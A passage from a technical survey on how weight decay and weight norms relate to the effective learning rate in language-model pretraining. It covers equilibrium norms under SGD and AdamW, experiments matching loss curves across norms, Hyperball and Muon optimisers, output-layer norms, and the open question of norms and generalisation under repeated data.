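Weight decay λ multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, describe SGD on scale-invariant weights with a stochastic differential equation. If G is the squared norm and one unit of time is one step, then

dG/dt = −2ηλG + η²V/G

where V is the total variance of the gradient noise when the weights have norm 1. The two terms balance at G = √(ηV/(2λ)). Each step then turns the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians, however large the noise is. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) had derived the same rate from the balance between growth and decay.

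Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extend the calculation to other optimisers by treating training as a random walk, in which gradient noise dominates each step. For a vector of C weights and a momentum parameter β, their results for AdamW compare with plain SGD as follows:

| Optimiser | Squared norm at equilibrium | Turn per step, in radians |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | √(ηV/(2λ)) | √(2ηλ) |
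| AdamW | ηC/(2λ) | √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)) |

With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, AdamW's weights settle at a root-mean-square size of 0.07, and their direction changes by about 0.19° per step. The squared norm moves 63% of the way to its equilibrium value in about 5,000 steps.

The norm alone does not determine the effective learning rate. Under AdamW, quadrupling η or dividing λ by four doubles the equilibrium norm, but quadrupling η doubles the angle the weights turn per step, while dividing λ by four halves it.

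Measurements on language models support the formula for the norm. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-style transformers with AdamW in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* and found that the singular values of each weight matrix grow in proportion to √(η/λ), while their relative sizes hardly change.

The equilibrium is only an average, and it depends on gradients that do not vanish. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier by full-batch gradient descent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Once the classifier fitted every image, the gradients became tiny while weight decay kept shrinking the weights. The shrinking weights raised the effective learning rate until the loss jumped, and the network repeatedly lost and regained perfect training accuracy. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) concludes more generally that SGD with weight decay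 and a constant learning rate cannot stay at a stable equilibrium and shows recurrent behaviour.

### Three forces on the norm

In *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, Ding (2026) measured what moves the norm in transformers with 70 million parameters. If AdamW moves the weights by −ηu before weight decay, one step changes the squared norm by almost exactly

−2η⟨w, u⟩ + η²‖u‖² − 2ηλ‖w‖²

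Ding calls these terms alignment, injection and decay. The table gives the size of each as a share of their combined size.

| Step | Root-mean-square weight | Alignment | Injection | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.021 | 93.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.066 | 88.7% | 4.3% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 78.9% | 3.7% | 17.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.087 | 49.9% | 1.5% | 48.6% |

The weights stop growing when alignment and decay nearly balance. Ding interprets alignment as the learning signal and injection as noise, but with momentum, noise alone also produces alignment. In the random-walk model of Kosson and colleagues, Ding's momentum parameter of 0.9 makes alignment 18 times as large as injection. The measured ratio was 20 or 21 up to step 10,000.

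The random walk also reproduces the norm. Starting from the measured size at step 250 and following Ding's learning-rate schedule, it gives root-mean-square weights of 0.068, 0.083 and 0.086 at the three later steps in the table. The weights in this run therefore grew about as much as we would expect if the updates contained no information about the data. As with T5, this does not mean the real updates were only noise.

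### Different norms, nearly identical loss curves

If all of a model's weights were scale-invariant, runs with the same starting direction and equal effective learning rates would have the same loss by symmetry. Transformers are not scale-invariant, so experiments have to test whether this holds for them. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models from the same initial weights on the same data in the same order. After warm-up, a comparison run followed a different learning-rate schedule from the reference run, and they rescaled its weight matrices after every step to keep η/‖w‖ equal to the reference run's. For example, when its learning rate was twice the reference run's, its weight norm was also twice as large.

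A Llama model with 124 million parameters was trained with learning rates that rose, fell or oscillated. The loss curves differed from the reference by 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average. Across 26 comparisons, the median difference was 0.0025 and the largest was below 0.005. The experiments covered models with about 100 million to 1 billion parameters, three text collections and three optimisers.

Ordinary variation between runs was several times larger. Changing only the Llama model's random initial weights produced an average difference of 0.011, and changing only the data order produced a difference of 0.016. Liu and colleagues measured this variation for only one configuration. The data-order figure is also a lenient basis for comparison, because the two runs compute their training losses on different batches.

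Several parts of a transformer break scale invariance. Most blocks add their output to their input, so shrinking a block's weights makes its output smaller relative to that input. Scaling the output layer changes how confident the predictions are, which changes the cross-entropy loss.

The ablations also count against symmetry as the explanation. The standard model normalises its attention queries and keys, and its other normalisation layers multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Removing or fixing these parts weakened the match:

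| Model | Average difference in loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0023 |
| No query and key normalisation | 0.0052 |
| No query and key normalisation, gains fixed | 0.0184 |

Fixing the gains makes the model more scale-invariant, but it made the match 3.5 times worse. The learned gains may adapt to offset changes in the weight scale, which would take time. Consistent with this, the match also weakened when the learning rate and norm oscillated faster, with the average difference rising from 0.0028 with two cycles over the run to 0.0075 with 32. Liu and colleagues suggest some form of compensation during training but leave the mechanism open.

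### Weight decay and Hyperball as learning-rate schedules

Liu and colleagues then asked whether the effective learning rate explains the effect of practical methods that control the norm. They trained one model with weight decay and one without. Under the same learning-rate schedule, their loss curves differed substantially. When they adjusted the second model's learning rate so that its effective learning rate matched the first's, without constraining its norm, the average difference fell to 0.0048.

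Liu and colleagues repeated the test with Hyperball, which *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) introduces. Hyperball keeps the norm of each weight matrix and of each update constant, but leaves out embeddings and normalisation gains because their size affects what the model computes. They applied it to Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each update matrix equal. When they matched the effective learning rate, a run with ordinary weight decay stayed within 0.0012 of the Hyperball run on average, after a brief initial mismatch. Both tests also worked in the reverse direction.

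They also fitted a formula for the loss curve to four runs without Hyperball and used it to predict the losses in two runs with Hyperball. The typical prediction error was 0.021 when the formula used the effective learning rate and 0.251 when it used the ordinary one.

This account explains why weight decay can look harmful early in training and helpful later. Weight decay limits norm growth, which keeps the effective learning rate high. The model then learns faster but also accumulates more noise, which hides the benefit until the effective learning rate falls and the noise fades. Liu and colleagues used the same reasoning to improve on weight decay. They kept the norm low at first, then made it grow faster than weight decay would allow. This made the effective learning rate fall faster at the end, which gave a lower final loss despite a larger weight norm.

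Papers on norm-controlled training from the second half of 2026 reach similar conclusions. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) compares weight decay with fixed weight norms in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Fixed norms gave a lower final loss when the learning rate followed a cosine decay, but a much higher one when the learning rate stayed constant for most of training, because the norms could not grow and thereby reduce the effective learning rate. When Yu and colleagues made the fixed-norm model's weights follow the norms from the weight-decay run, the final losses differed by less than 0.0002.

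They also designed a schedule in which the effective learning rate falls roughly as 1/√t, adjusted to reach a chosen final value. With fixed norms, this schedule lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with a cosine schedule, in runs on 128 billion and 500 billion tokens. A weight-decay run given the same effective learning rates reproduced the improved loss curve. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) likewise traces the characteristic behaviour of Hyperball-style optimisers to a larger effective learning rate early in training.

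Training can work well without a fixed norm. The optimiser in *MuonGS* removes the part of each Muon update that points along the weights, as AdamP does for Adam. The norm can still grow, but no faster than √t at a constant learning rate. In long runs, this method reached a lower validation loss than Muon with Hyperball, with an estimated speed-up of up to about 15%.

The effective learning rate is also easier to extrapolate to longer training. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used shorter runs to predict the best learning rate for a model with 707 million parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The shorter runs took 13% as much compute as the full run. If they extrapolated the ordinary learning rate, the model would need 17% more compute to reach the best loss. Extrapolating the effective learning rate reduced this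 excess to 1.2%.

In these pretraining runs, the norm therefore carries little information about the loss beyond its effect on step size. A larger norm can accompany a higher loss if the effective learning rate was already too low, or a lower loss if it was still too high.

### An optimal norm for the output layer

The output layer is a possible exception, because its scale directly affects the model's confidence. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this layer's operator norm, which is the largest score it could give any token for an input of standard size, rather than the Euclidean norm of its weights. They trained models with 69 million to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 138 billion tokens, mostly without weight decay, and searched for the best learning rate and batch size.

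With the smallest model, the best combination of learning rate and batch size gave an output norm near 128 for every amount of data. Across models of different widths and depths, the best norm was about 170. For a given amount of data, every batch size reached the best norm at some learning rate, but only one of these combinations gave the lowest loss.

The best norm also depends on the training method and architecture. It was about 2,000 for Adam with momentum and about 8 in a model without normalisation before the output layer. Filatov and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, which change both the norm and the size of each step, so their results do not show whether the best norm itself improves the loss or is a by-product of good training settings.

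### Repeated data

The language-model experiments of Liu and colleagues and of Filatov and colleagues used little or no repeated data, so the generalisation gap was close to zero whatever the norm. These experiments show that the norm can grow or shrink without much effect on the loss, but they cannot show whether the norm affects the generalisation gap when that gap is larger. Liu and colleagues also caution that matching loss curves do not imply matching weights, internal representations or performance on other tasks.

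One of their experiments did repeat its data, training a small image classifier on ImageNet for about 20 passes. Matching the effective learning rate kept the loss curves within about 0.003 of each other on average. But they compared only training losses, so the networks could still have generalised differently.

In Ding's runs, the typical weight size peaked at 0.076 with 8 million tokens repeated 31 times, compared with 0.069 for a data set of 118 million tokens. A difference this small would be a weak signal of memorisation. The runs also differed in ways other than repetition, so they give only a rough indication of how repetition affects the norm.

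If all the weights are scale-invariant, two runs that start in the same direction, see the same batches and have the same effective learning rates make the same predictions at every step, even when data are repeated. Their generalisation gaps are therefore equal, however different their norms. A capacity bound based on the norm would still differ between them.

Without scale invariance, the step size may not fully explain the norm's effect. It did not seem to account for the delay at high norms in the two-layer grokking experiments of Truong and colleagues. One could test the norm's effect on generalisation directly by training networks without normalisation for multiple passes over the same examples, with different norms but equal effective learning rates, and comparing their losses on fresh data.
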